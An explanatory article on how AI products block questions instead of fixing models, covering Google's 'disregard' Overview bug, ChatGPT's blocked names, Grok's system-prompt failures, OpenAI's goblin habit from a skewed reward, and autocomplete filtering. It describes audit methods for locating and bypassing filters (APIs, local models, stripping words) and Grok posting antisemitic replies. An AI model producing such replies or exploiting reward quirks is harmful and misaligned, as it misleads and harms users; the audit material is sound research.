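# Blocking specific questions as a fix for bad AI answers

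## What does it mean to block a question instead of correcting the answer?

When an AI product gives a bad answer, the company can correct whatever produced the answer or stop the product from answering that question. Stopping it is usually quicker. The company leaves the AI unchanged and adds a rule outside it that withholds the answer when somebody types the troublesome words. Such a rule is a query-level block, where a query is whatever a user types or says to a search engine or chatbot.

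### The "disregard" case

A fairly harmless example comes from Google, which often shows an AI Overview, a summary that an AI writes from web pages, above its ordinary search results. For years, searching for a single word brought up a dictionary box at the top of the page, but AI Overviews have since replaced it. On Friday 22 May 2026, people noticed that the Overview for "disregard" contained no definition and read like a chatbot's reply to an order. Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) quoted one version as "Understood! I'll ignore the previous prompt and start fresh."

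Peters (2026) reported in The Verge article *Google's AI search is so broken* that, by that afternoon, a search for "disregard" no longer produced an AI Overview. A list of news stories about the fault appeared first instead. But searches for "ignore" and "skip" still produced chatbot replies. The reply to "skip" included a guess that the user had sent a test message or made a typo.

Other words triggered the same fault. Android Authority got odd replies to "remember", "start", "finished" and "forget", even after adding "definition" to the search. Futurism found the fault with "cancel" and also with "love me", which is unlikely to be a dictionary search. The Overview replied to "love me" with "I love you! Consider me your go-to digital confidante." Google told several outlets that AI Overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and that a fix would come soon. It also told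 MacRumors that the bug was unrelated to the Search redesign it had announced earlier that week (*Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google*).

The general fix is harder to date. On 15 June, Mehta (2026) wrote in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* that it had not yet arrived. A Reddit user had searched for "you mean a lot to me" and got the reply "the feeling is mutual", and Mehta got much the same reply to the same search. On 26 June, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said on a podcast that Google had found the bug and fixed it. PPC Land (2026) reports Reid's explanation of the cause, but not when or how Google fixed it. Google had started to offer definitions for a much longer list of words in many more languages, and with "ignore", in Reid's words, "the system thought it was a command instead of a definition." That explains "ignore" and "disregard" well but "love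 me" less well, and it leaves open whether one repair dealt with both problems.

### What the company could have changed

A product like this is built around a model, a large program that takes in text and produces text in response. The EU's AI Act, in the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describes an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Because the model works this way and holds no list of questions with approved answers, it has no entry for "disregard" that anyone could correct.

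Developers shape a model's behaviour by training it on huge numbers of examples, adjusting its internal numbers slightly each time to make the outputs they want more likely. A long first round on general text gives the model its broad abilities, and later rounds refine it for particular work. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in *AI Safety* (2026), found that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the first round. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes one of these techniques. For AI Mode, its more conversational form of AI search, Google rewarded the model during training for statements that were more likely to be accurate and that the source material supported. Retraining changes the numbers used for every later query, so it can improve answers to wordings that no one at the company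 has thought of, but it can also make answers worse that were fine before.

The product is the whole system the user interacts with: the model, its instructions, the search index, the filters and the page that shows the answer. The deployer is the company that runs the product for users. Google built its own model, so it is both developer and deployer, but many deployers rent a model from another company and may be unable to retrain it.

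A model and a product built on it can behave quite differently. Mehta sent the same endearments to the Gemini app, ChatGPT and Claude, and all of them replied with polite thanks and no affection. Gemini and Google Search run on the same underlying models, according to Reid's remarks in PPC Land, though AI Overviews use a customised version. The underlying model may still be part of the cause, but the comparison suggests that much of the trouble came from what Google changed in the model, or added around it, to make a search feature.

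Some bad answers come from the material the model receives. To write an Overview, the system runs several related searches, a technique PPC Land describes in a separate explainer, and the model works from the pages they return. If those pages are bad, even a competent summary of them will be bad. This happened soon after AI Overviews launched in the United States in May 2024, when somebody searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" Almost the only page on the web that addressed the question was satire, which a geological software company had republished on its site, and the Overview followed it closely. *AI Overviews*, a Google post from that month, explained the episode and described the company's response, which included limits on satire and on the use of forum posts where they could give misleading advice. Those changes altered what the model received and required no retraining.

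A deployer can also leave the model and its material alone and change the rule that determines whether an answer appears. Google's word for this is triggering. An AI Overview is supposed to appear only where Google's systems have high confidence in it and expect it to add something to the ordinary results, and the 2024 post lists new triggering restrictions among the repairs. A query-level block is a triggering rule that always comes out as "no" for the queries it matches. (How the matching works, from exact words to software that estimates a query's subject, is a matter of its own.)

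Google could have fixed "disregard" in any of three ways. It could have trained the model to treat a lone verb in a search box as a request for its meaning. It could have changed the text sent to the model so that it explicitly asked for a definition of the word. Or it could have stopped showing an Overview for that search. By Friday afternoon, the visible change was that the Overview was gone. "Ignore" was still failing in the same way, so the underlying cause was evidently still there.

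It is not certain that anyone at Google added "disregard" to a blocklist, the stored list of words and patterns that trigger a block. The Logical Indian wrote that Google had "started disabling" the Overviews for such terms, which is the natural reading. But Google also aims to show no Overviews for hard news, and "disregard" was news by that afternoon, so an existing rule may have blocked the word automatically. The user sees the same page either way, but an accidental block could end by itself once the news stories fade.

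A search page without its Overview still shows links, but a chatbot that blocks a question has to display something in place of the answer. It usually displays a canned refusal, which is a fixed message that stays the same whatever the details of the query. A trained refusal can sound very similar, but the model writes it because it has been trained to decline, and both the wording and the decision can vary with the details of the question. Users often can't tell the two apart. The deployer needs to, because editing the list of blocked questions only removes canned refusals.

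### One wording, a topic, or the whole feature

A block can cover a broad set of questions or just one wording, as the block on "disregard" seems to have done. Google says it generally avoids such narrow fixes. "We don't simply 'fix' queries one by one," the company wrote in 2024, preferring changes that improve results for broad sets of queries, including ones it has not yet seen. That preference makes sense because Google says in *Maximize access to information* that 15% of each day's searches are new to it, and no list of exact wordings can include those in advance. The same policy page allows staff to block content by hand in limited, well-defined situations where the content breaks Google's rules.

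Blocking questions one at a time can be reasonable if the faults are rare and unrelated. Google reported in 2024 that it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an Overview. That figure covers obscene, harmful or otherwise violating text, but not Overviews that are merely wrong. In the command-word fault, by contrast, many wordings failed together and, at least for the dictionary words, from a single cause. Blocking such wordings only as people report them leaves the unreported ones still failing.

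A topic block covers every query on a subject, however the user phrases it. For example, Google aims to show no AI Overviews for hard news, and it also tries to keep them off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous subjects. These blocks cover wordings that nobody has listed, but they also overblock, which means they withhold answers that would have been acceptable. Many summaries of the day's news would presumably have been accurate, and the hard news block withholds those too.

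A topic block probably would not have dealt with "disregard", because that word, "skip", "finished" and "love me" have no subject in common. Each could be a remark to a chatbot, but a rule that hid the Overview for anything that could be an instruction would also hide it for "run", "paint" and "boil an egg".

A company can also turn off the whole feature. In October 2026 some users of Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles, found that they could not click through to the sources of its AI summaries. Southern (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's Rajan Patel attributed the dead links to a bug in an experiment and said Google had turned the experiment off. Nobody had to work out which summaries were affected. Switching off a feature removes all the faulty wording but also every good answer, which is easier to accept for an experiment than for a feature with billions of users. AARP's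 *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* notes that users cannot turn off AI Overviews in Search themselves.

### Why a blocked answer looks repaired

Someone who reports a bad answer will normally check on it later by typing the same words again. If the company has blocked those words, the bad answer is gone, which looks like a repair to the user. India TV (2026) drew this conclusion on 23 May, writing that Google "appears to have fixed the issue" because a search for "disregard" was showing the word's meaning again. Peters had been more careful the day before and typed two more words.

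The check is also weak because these products do not give the same response every time. Engadget's *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* (2026) reports that staff ran the faulty search twice in a private browser window and got the proper definition the first time and the chatbot reply the second. One clean result might mean a repair, a block, or luck. In 2024, when fake screenshots of absurd Overviews were circulating, Google encouraged people to run the searches themselves. That works reasonably well for exposing a fake on the day it appears, but not a week later, because a genuine bad answer that Google has since blocked will also look like a fake.

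Publicity makes this worse because it draws attention to a single wording. Almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat until the screenshots spread, and then many people asked in those exact words. A deployer that blocks the famous wording immediately removes most of the embarrassment. People who encounter the same fault through other wordings can't tell that the fix left them out.

Telling a block from a repair requires trying similar queries several times each, such as synonyms, longer phrasings, and the same word followed by "definition". When an outsider systematically sends many chosen queries and records the responses, this is called an audit. The figure to look for is the block's coverage, which is the share of problem queries it catches, weighted by how often people ask each one. Leakage is one minus coverage.

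In an invented example, people send Google 1,000 searches a day that trigger the command fault: 600 for "disregard", 250 for "ignore" and 150 for other words. Blocking "disregard" gives 60% coverage and 40% leakage. Two weeks later, people have tired of the joke, and searches for "disregard" fall to 50 a day while the others stay the same. The unchanged block now catches 50 of 450 problem queries, or about 11%. This kind of change is called drift. New events, new models and new settings also cause it.

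How much leakage matters depends on the subject. With "disregard", people only had to scroll down to find the Merriam-Webster link, and Reid treated the bug as low-stakes largely for that reason. Google tests medical and financial queries more heavily before launch, but Reid acknowledges in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Head Of Search* (2026) that bugs get through there too. If the faulty answer gives the normal range for a liver test, 40% leakage means many people still read it. Evaluating a block therefore requires knowing how much of the fault it removes, for how long, and how much it hinders people with ordinary questions, compared with what retraining the model would have achieved and cost.

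## How does a block work, and where in the product does it sit?

A query passes through several steps between the text box and the answer, and a deployer can block it at almost any of them. Companies rarely publish how they arrange these steps, and a product may skip some or run them in a different order. Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Is voting in European elections compulsory?" The answer depends on the country, and in 2024 five EU members required it. But in July of that year ChatGPT replied that none did, as Romano, Stanusch and colleagues found in *Chatbots*, a report by the research group AI Forensics. A deployer that had seen this mistake might well block the question.

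### Matching the words

The product usually tidies the text before checking it against the blocklist. It might turn capitals into small letters, strip out punctuation and extra spaces, and replace look-alike characters with standard ones, so that one stored entry matches many typed versions of the same words. Engineers can change this code in an afternoon, but they then have to recheck every rule that depends on it. If the code tidies too little, a stray hyphen gets a query past the list. Too much tidying makes different words identical. For example, removing accents turns the Spanish "papá" (dad) into "papa" (potato), so a rule about one also catches the other.

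An exact match compares the whole tidied query with a stored one. It almost never blocks anything by mistake, but it misses "Do I have to vote in the European elections?" A keyword rule triggers when a stored word or phrase appears anywhere in the text. A rule for "European elections" would catch both questions, but it would also block "When are the European elections?", which the chatbot might answer well. Adding or removing an entry of either kind takes minutes.

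ChatGPT had a keyword rule of this sort in late 2024, when users discovered that it would not write the name "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that typing the name anywhere in a conversation brought up the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. The names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Programmer Simon Willison's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* also lists Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

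The rule matched only a string of letters, so it couldn't distinguish between people with the same name. Some users guessed that the target was David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family, but IFLScience noted that "David de Rothschild" caused no error. Anyone asking about another David Mayer, such as a theatre historian, got no answer.

404 Media reported that ChatGPT also failed when asked to read "reyam divad" from right to left. That request doesn't contain the name, but a correct reply would. The simplest explanation is that the same filter ran on both the user's message and the model's output.

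OpenAI did not publish the list or explain it, but it probably added names for several different reasons. According to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*, the company had apparently hard-coded the names (written them directly into the program) in response to people like Hood, an Australian mayor about whom ChatGPT had made false statements. Willison notes that Hood and OpenAI settled out of court. Turley had complained publicly that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal about him. Scorza had asked OpenAI to delete his data under EU privacy law, according to ZME Science, but Zittrain said he had made no such request.

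Users noticed the block on "David Mayer" over a weekend, and the name worked again when Techdirt's writer checked that Monday. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other names were still blocked on Tuesday. So a deployer can lift one entry within a day or two and leave the rest in place. But blocking Hood's name only prevents false claims about people called Brian Hood, and the model remains just as likely to invent a scandal about somebody who isn't on the list.

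### Matching the meaning

Similarity matching is a way to catch paraphrases. Software converts each query into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. It then compares the new query with each stored problem query, commonly by treating the two lists as arrows and calculating the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

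The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the arrows. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If the stored question is at (3, 4) and the new one is at (4, 3), the score is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. With the threshold at 0.9, the product blocks the new question.

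A deployer can add a stored example or change the threshold in minutes, but changing the threshold widens or narrows the range of questions that every entry matches. The method works badly where one word changes the right answer. "Is voting compulsory in Belgium?" and "Is voting compulsory in Estonia?" would probably score as very similar, although the model may be right about one country and wrong about the other.

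A topic classifier is a separate, usually smaller model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to belong to a category, such as elections or self-harm. Romano and colleagues describe chatbot moderation similarly, as an added layer that computes a risk level from the user's text and the model's response and stops the conversation if the level is too high. Deployers that rent a model often get such filters with it. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), researchers asked models to judge whether social media posts broke the rules, and the filters on Microsoft's and Google's services flagged some of the posts as harmful input.

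Making a classifier stricter or looser can be as easy as changing a setting, but adding a new topic means collecting examples and retraining it. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures. They tested Gemini with its adjustable safety filters off and with the default settings, and it refused more often with the filters on. They attribute this to the filters, which is probably right, though the two runs also used different versions of Gemini.

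Classifiers can also react to text that the user never typed. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) describes a test in which software sent each model a question about a company along with passages from its annual report. All three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned Chinese liquor maker, and returned the error "Content Exists Risk". The questions were about things like revenue growth, but the report quoted a speech by Xi Jinping. Ralph Lauren's report mentioned that protests in Hong Kong had disrupted business, and this triggered the filters of two other Chinese companies, Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot's filter also refused six questions about Nintendo for no visible reason.

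Only 18 such refusals remained in the final data, out of 23,736 attempts with Chinese models. But they were concentrated, so an analyst who covers Moutai would run into them repeatedly.

### Deciding whether to show an AI answer

In a search engine, the next step is deciding whether a query triggers an AI answer. Google tightened this step in May 2024, after AI Overviews had recommended eating rocks and using glue to keep cheese on pizza. The company reported more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical queries, which should not get an Overview. It also restricted queries where Overviews "were not proving to be as helpful" and tightened its existing limits on health queries.

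A nonsense detector might well have caught "How many rocks should I eat?", but probably not the question that led to the glue answer. Getting cheese to stick to pizza is a normal thing to ask about, as Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* pointed out, and so is the religion of American presidents, which Overviews also got wrong. The glue advice came from a discussion forum, so Google's new limit on forum posts as source material was the more relevant repair. The restriction based on helpfulness could in principle catch sensible questions too, because it depends on how well the answers have done. Nobody has to describe the bad queries in advance, but some people must get poor answers first.

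Platformer's reporter saw an Overview that recommended eating one to three rocks a day, and found it gone within days. Google doesn't say in its account which change removed it. Either the nonsense detector or the limits on satire could have done it. Google also mentions "established processes" for removing individual responses that break its policies, and advice to eat rocks is arguably harmful enough to qualify.

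### Instructions in the prompt

If no rule stops the query, the product sends it to the model with a system prompt, which contains the deployer's written instructions and is normally hidden from the user. The deployer in the voting example could add "For questions about voting rules, refer the user to the national election authority." This instruction takes effect with the next query, and the model can apply it to wordings and languages that nobody listed. But the model may also ignore it in a long conversation, or wrongly apply it to a question about voting in a school election.

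A bad instruction takes effect just as quickly. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs Grok as an account that answers posts on X. In early July 2025, xAI changed the system prompt so that Grok would assume media viewpoints are biased, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Another update went live late on 7 July, and Grok began posting antisemitic replies, some with Nazi references that users had not asked for. xAI paused the replies the following evening, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

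xAI blamed old code, active for 16 hours, that had made Grok imitate extremist posts by users. The Decoder describes the fault as an outdated instruction in the prompt: Grok was to match the tone and context of posts on X and not to shy away from politically incorrect statements. xAI removed the instructions, rebuilt the surrounding system and published the new prompt. In the statement, which The Post Millennial quotes at length, xAI wrote that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model." That fits the timing, since the trouble began with the update. But being told to be politically incorrect doesn't require anybody to praise Nazis, and a differently trained model might have taken the same instruction much less far.

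Within about a week xAI was patching the prompt of Grok 4, its new model. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. One new line in the prompt required answers to come from independent analysis. Questions of only a few words could trigger either fault, and a list of blocked phrasings would have been a poor way to catch them.

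xAI had to maintain more than one prompt. After the antisemitic posts it deleted the permission for politically incorrect statements from the prompt for Grok 3, but The Decoder found a similar permission in the prompt for Grok 4. A repair to one prompt doesn't carry over to another unless somebody copies it.

Deployers also use prompts to curb habits that come from training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Investigators traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, the scoring system used to train that personality tended to give higher marks to answers with creature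 words. The habit then spread to answers without the personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's outputs as training data.

OpenAI retired the personality, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. When employees tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it talked about goblins again, so the company added an instruction to the prompt. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* quotes the instruction, which told Codex never to talk about goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query." For users who liked the goblins, OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction. The command is useful only because the instruction left the habit in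 the model. The instruction was a temporary fix for a training fault until a model trained on the corrected data could replace GPT-5.5.

### The model and the check on its answer

Once a query reaches the model, the model can still refuse to answer if it has been trained to. This refusal can depend on the question's meaning and the surrounding conversation, and it remains in place when someone runs the model outside the company's product. But it is the slowest part to change, and as the goblins show, training aimed at one situation can affect answers in others.

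The output check runs after the model and applies the same kinds of rule to the answer, so the deployer doesn't have to predict how people will phrase the question. In the voting example, a check could look for any answer claiming that no member state has compulsory voting. Keyword rules on output are as quick to edit as those on input, but they can also miss their target, because the model can word the false claim in many ways. Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still producing it. The deployer can hold the text back until the check has finished, which makes the product feel slow, or display it immediately and withdraw it if it fails the check.

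The Chinese company DeepSeek seems to have chosen to withdraw answers in its app after they start to appear. In January 2025, for *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, Meyer (2025) asked the app about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. The app began to type out an account of the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and displayed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." It did the same with a question about the Uyghurs. Evidently the model had produced an answer and something else had removed it. Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* reports the same pattern. Gazzetta rewrote one piece of content many times and concluded that the second system responds to meaning rather than particular words, but calls this an inference because it could not inspect the system.

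DeepSeek also lets people download R1, the model that Meyer used in the app, and run it without the app's filters. The full model is too large for a laptop, so Meyer tried a smaller version on a MacBook, and it answered both questions. The smaller versions are Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models, to which DeepSeek added some of R1's abilities, so Meyer had changed the model as well as leaving the app. The test therefore doesn't show that all the blocking happened in the app.

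In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that the full R1 model has restrictions of its own, which remain when people run it privately. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on certain Chinese political subjects it skipped the reasoning and either refused or gave a stock statement of the government's position. The team collected about 10,030 prompts that had this effect, after removing questions that other companies' models also flagged as unsafe. Stock statements made up 97.3% of the responses and open refusals 2.7%. The team chose these prompts because they set off the behaviour, so the figures don't indicate how often R1 does this in ordinary use.

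In one example, the team asked R1 to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, almost exactly what Meyer asked. Their R1 refused immediately, while the one in the app had started to answer. The difference may have come from chance, the wording, or how DeepSeek ran the model. DeepSeek appears to use both methods, training the model to avoid some subjects and using a filter to withdraw answers it gives anyway, so removing the filter would not restore every answer.

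Training can also make a model omit information without refusing to answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek rarely refused outright, but that its final answers sometimes left out material from its reasoning, especially when the prompt mentioned the Chinese government.

### How outsiders tell the layers apart

*DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues at AI Forensics, 2025) adapts a distinction from social media research between active and passive moderation. It defines active moderation as intervening through an additional layer on top of the model, and passive moderation as fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). By these definitions, a query-level block is active and a trained refusal is passive. System prompts fit neither category well, because editing one doesn't retrain the model, but the model still writes the refusal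 itself.

When an active layer stops a query, the last step is to display a canned refusal. In 2024 Microsoft's Copilot used "Looks like I can't respond to this topic. Explore Bing Search results." A deployer can rewrite this message in minutes, and a poor one can confuse users. ChatGPT's name filter displayed an error message that didn't reveal that OpenAI had blocked anything on purpose, and Reddit users came up with conspiracy theories about the Rothschilds. Once ChatGPT could write the name again, The Independent asked it why it hadn't been able to before. The reply gave "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets" as possible reasons. A model normally has no record of the filters around it, so that reply is best treated as a guess.

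Identical messages are the easiest sign of an active layer to look for. Noels and colleagues counted a refusal as canned if exactly the same text came back for a set number of clearly different questions. They also treated error messages as filtering, and attributed the remaining refusals to the model's training. They found canned refusals from the Russian chatbots GigaChat and YandexGPT, and errors from DeepSeek and Gemini. But a repeated sentence is weak evidence on its own, because models can learn stock phrases. DeepSeek's reply about the dissident Liu Xiaobo in that study began "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question". The R1 that Naseh and colleagues ran began its reply about Tiananmen with the same sentence.

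The web page's code is more reliable evidence, if outsiders can read it. Romano and colleagues found that Copilot's page normally marked an answer as a block of text, but marked a blocked one as a "meta-disclaimer", which always had the same wording. The product was evidently handling these messages separately from the model's own writing. The label doesn't show which rule was responsible, so the team removed election-related words from a blocked prompt a few at a time until the chatbot answered.

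An answer that disappears midway is good evidence that the product checks the model's output, because a model can't delete text it has already produced. A product whose answers never disappear could still have such a check, since the deployer may hold answers back until the check is complete.

Many companies also sell access to their models through a developer interface, or API, which other companies' programs use to send text to the model. If the public product refuses a question that the model answers through the API, the block may be in a layer added to the product. After Google introduced its election block in 2024, the Gemini website refused all ten campaign prompts that AI Forensics had used, but the Gemini models answered them through the API. Willison found that the blocked names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) found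 that the protections companies add to their consumer products can make a real difference to safety.

But an API can have filters too. In the test with annual reports, Moonshot's own API refused 20 questions for its Kimi K2.6 model as "high risk", but the same requests all got answers when sent through an intermediary company. If the model had been refusing, the route should not have mattered. A test through the intermediary alone would have missed the filter. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned error codes to sensitive prompts about Taiwan, and interprets these as a sign that a server stopped the prompts before they reached the model. That is plausible, but the study's requests also went through an intermediary, which could have produced the errors itself.

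The clearest test of whether a block is in the model or in the company's software around it is to download the model and repeat the question without that software, as Naseh and colleagues did. This isn't possible with Gemini or the models behind ChatGPT, because Google and OpenAI keep them on their own servers.

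## What does the record of search autocomplete show?

Autocomplete suggests searches while someone types in a search box. Google and Microsoft's Bing were removing unwanted suggestions more than ten years before anyone complained about "disregard", and outsiders have tested those removals since at least 2013. The suggestions are searches rather than answers, but when one goes wrong, the companies face much the same choice between a block and a repair.

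### How suggestions appear and disappear

Google calls its suggestions "predictions" and draws them mainly from common searches that match what the user has typed. It also considers the user's language, location and past searches, and any sudden rise in interest. So a phrase can appear as a suggestion because many people typed it, even if no one at Google has read it.

Automated filters first check predictions for wording that is violent, sexually explicit, hateful, disparaging or dangerous, or that leads to such pages. They also hold back predictions that are unlikely to bring up reliable pages, such as unconfirmed rumours after a news event. If a prediction that breaks Google's rules gets past the filters, staff remove it along with "closely-related variations". Google doesn't explain how closely related a variation has to be.

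Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues (2020), Microsoft researchers who could examine Bing's search logs, describe the usual tools for moderating search suggestions in *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation*. The simplest are keyword rules and exact matches. A keyword rule against "scum" also removes "pond scum". An exact match blocks only one query, and keeps blocking it even if an updated model would have allowed it again.

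Templates can block more suggestions than rules against specific phrases. A template that combines any person's name with any word from a list of insults can block "why is [name] so [insult]" for everybody. Such rules catch short, common phrasings but tend to miss longer or more unusual ones. Trained models catch more of those, but they also remove more harmless suggestions.

When a search engine removes a suggestion, the next candidate takes its place and may be just as bad. One remedy is an "N-strike" rule, which removes all suggestions when the filters find N or more bad candidates near the top. By 2020, neither Google nor Bing suggested anything after "jews are", "muslims are" or "catholics are", though Hazen and colleagues couldn't say which mechanism was responsible in any particular case.

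### An audit in 2013

The journalism researcher Nick Diakopoulos tested Google's and Bing's autocomplete filters for the Slate article *Sex, Violence, and Autocomplete Algorithms*. He took 110 sex-related words from academic linguists and the slang site Urban Dictionary, automatically sent each one to both search engines, and treated a word that produced no suggestions as probably blocked.

Google blocked more of the words than Bing, but the two filtered differently. Google showed no suggestions for "dick", while Bing removed the rude ones and kept "dick's sporting goods". Bing also treated some rude words as typing errors, so "jizz" led to suggestions about jazz. Counting only the words that returned no suggestions therefore misses some of Bing's filtering.

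Google and Microsoft both blocked too much in some cases and too little in others. Bing offered no suggestions for "homosexual", and a Microsoft spokesperson said that "seemingly benign queries can lead to adult content." That could justify removing particular suggestions, but Bing removed them all, even for people looking for history or health advice. Both engines were much stricter when Diakopoulos put "child" in front of the sexual words, but each still offered some suggestions that pointed towards child sexual abuse material. In Tow Center's *Autocompletions on Google and Bing*, Diakopoulos treats these as more serious than the other failures to block suggestions because the material is illegal.

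To test how the filters handled violence, Diakopoulos put 348 verbs into the forms "How to X" and "How can I X". The filters blocked "how to molest" and "how to brutalize" but allowed "how to dismember a human body" and "how to poison a cat". Many of the other suggestions were about defeating an opponent in a video game. Blocking a list of violent verbs would work badly because whether "how to beat" is alarming depends on the next word.

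Google admitted that it missed things. It said that a committee met periodically to review complaints and propose changes to the engineers, and that the algorithm went through hundreds of updates a year. The results therefore show only how autocomplete behaved at the time. An empty menu also doesn't prove that Google blocked a word, because few people may search for it, and some of the Urban Dictionary's slang is probably rare.

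### "Are Jews evil" and the phrases next to it

In early December 2016 the Guardian reporter Carole Cadwalladr typed "are Jews" into Google, which suggested "are jews evil". She found similar suggestions after "are women". Google said it acted within hours of hearing about them on a Friday. By Monday "are jews evil" and the suggestions about women were gone, according to The Times of Israel's *Google removes ‘are Jews evil’ search suggestion*. But typing "are Muslims" still produced "are Muslims bad", which the Guardian had reported in its article about the other suggestions.

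Google didn't explain the difference. Staff may have judged the phrase about Muslims separately and decided to keep it. Or they may have removed each phrase along with similar ones, but not counted a sentence about another religion as similar. To a reader, both phrases plainly had the same fault, a group's name followed by an insult. Google had faced a similar problem in 2015, when it removed antisemitic responses to "Who runs Hollywood?"

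Removing the suggestion also did not in itself change the results page. According to The Outline, Cadwalladr had found a link to the neo-Nazi site Stormfront in third place for "are Jews", and anyone who typed the words in full would still have searched the same index.

In 2017, Google introduced tools for reporting bad predictions. In February 2018, more than a year after the removals, Wired's Issie Lapowsky found the suggestions "Islamists are evil" and "feminists are sexist", according to Inverse. These phrases start with the group, whereas the earlier ones started with "are", a small grammatical change that makes the wording completely different. When Inverse ran its own searches later that year, "Gays are" and "Black people are" produced no suggestions. Google seems to have moved from deleting individual phrases to removing every suggestion for certain openings, which also blocks insults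 that nobody has reported.

Google also expanded its written rules. In April 2018 it announced that it would remove more types of prediction, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Autocomplete Search Prediction Changes* (2018). The next month, The Outline (2018) reported on offensive suggestions on YouTube, which Google owns, and Google said its teams had learned of them on a Sunday. A broader policy lets staff remove more phrases, but someone still has to find them.

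Google's rules now cover much more than hate and obscenity. They exclude predictions that could be read as a position for or against a politician or party, or as a claim about the integrity of an election. They also exclude hazardous health claims and unsupported accusations of serious wrongdoing. Google allows exceptions for educational, historical and artistic material, and for predictions that help people follow current events.

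Later studies found the filtering uneven. *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?* (2023) compared Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo. The engines heavily filtered suggestions about sexual orientation, religion, political groups and nationalities or peoples, but only lightly filtered those about age and gender, where derogatory stereotypes remained. Bad publicity can't fully explain that pattern, because suggestions about women had received it too. In 2013 UN Women built an advertising campaign around real suggestions such as "women shouldn't have rights", and the Guardian's article also covered suggestions about women.

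Yahoo was the most permissive of the three. Liu, Pinoli and colleagues (2024) studied Google and the Chinese search engine Baidu in *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu* and found negative suggestions about every social group they examined.

### July 2024: a rule that events overtook

On 13 July 2024 a gunman shot at Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. When people began typing a search about the assassination attempt, Google's autocomplete wouldn't complete it. Roger Marshall, a Republican senator from Kansas, wrote to the company on 31 July, and Google's head of government affairs for the US and Canada answered on 12 August.

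Isakowitz (2024) explained that Google's systems prohibited autocomplete predictions about hypothetical political violence against current figures. The protection covered a category of searches, not a specific event. Suggesting searches about assassinating Trump would have been wrong before the shooting on 13 July, but the same protection was still running straight afterwards. Isakowitz called these systems "out-of-date" and said that Google had begun to correct them through "systematic improvements", not manual fixes, once it heard about the problem.

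Users had also complained that typing "President Donald" brought up no relevant predictions. Isakowitz blamed a separate bug, which had also affected predictions for several other former presidents, including Barack Obama, and left "vice president k" with none.

Trump's supporters suspected that Google was hiding the story to hurt their candidate during an election campaign. Marshall had asked about President Truman, the target of an assassination attempt in 1950, whom Google's filters treated differently. Hazen and colleagues had noted in 2020, before the shooting, that some people already believed search engines filtered suggestions to favour one party.

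Google's explanation fits the facts better. A rule about current figures would not block predictions about Truman. A block designed to help the Democrats would probably not have affected "vice president k", the obvious start of a search for Kamala Harris, who became Trump's opponent that summer. But Isakowitz was defending the company and gave outsiders no details they could check, such as the wording of the rule or the date when the predictions came back. He also did not explain in the letter what caused the "President Donald" bug.

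Even a filtering rule that treats every politician alike can produce autocomplete suggestions that look partisan. Hazen and colleagues give an example of the suggestions that follow a controversial person's name and "is". Before filtering, they include "a liar", "a joke" and "evil". Removing the insults moves the next candidates up, so the list becomes "back", "right" and "awesome". The person's opponents might reasonably think someone chose the praise, though nobody did. Hazen and colleagues suggest that showing only neutral searches would avoid this.

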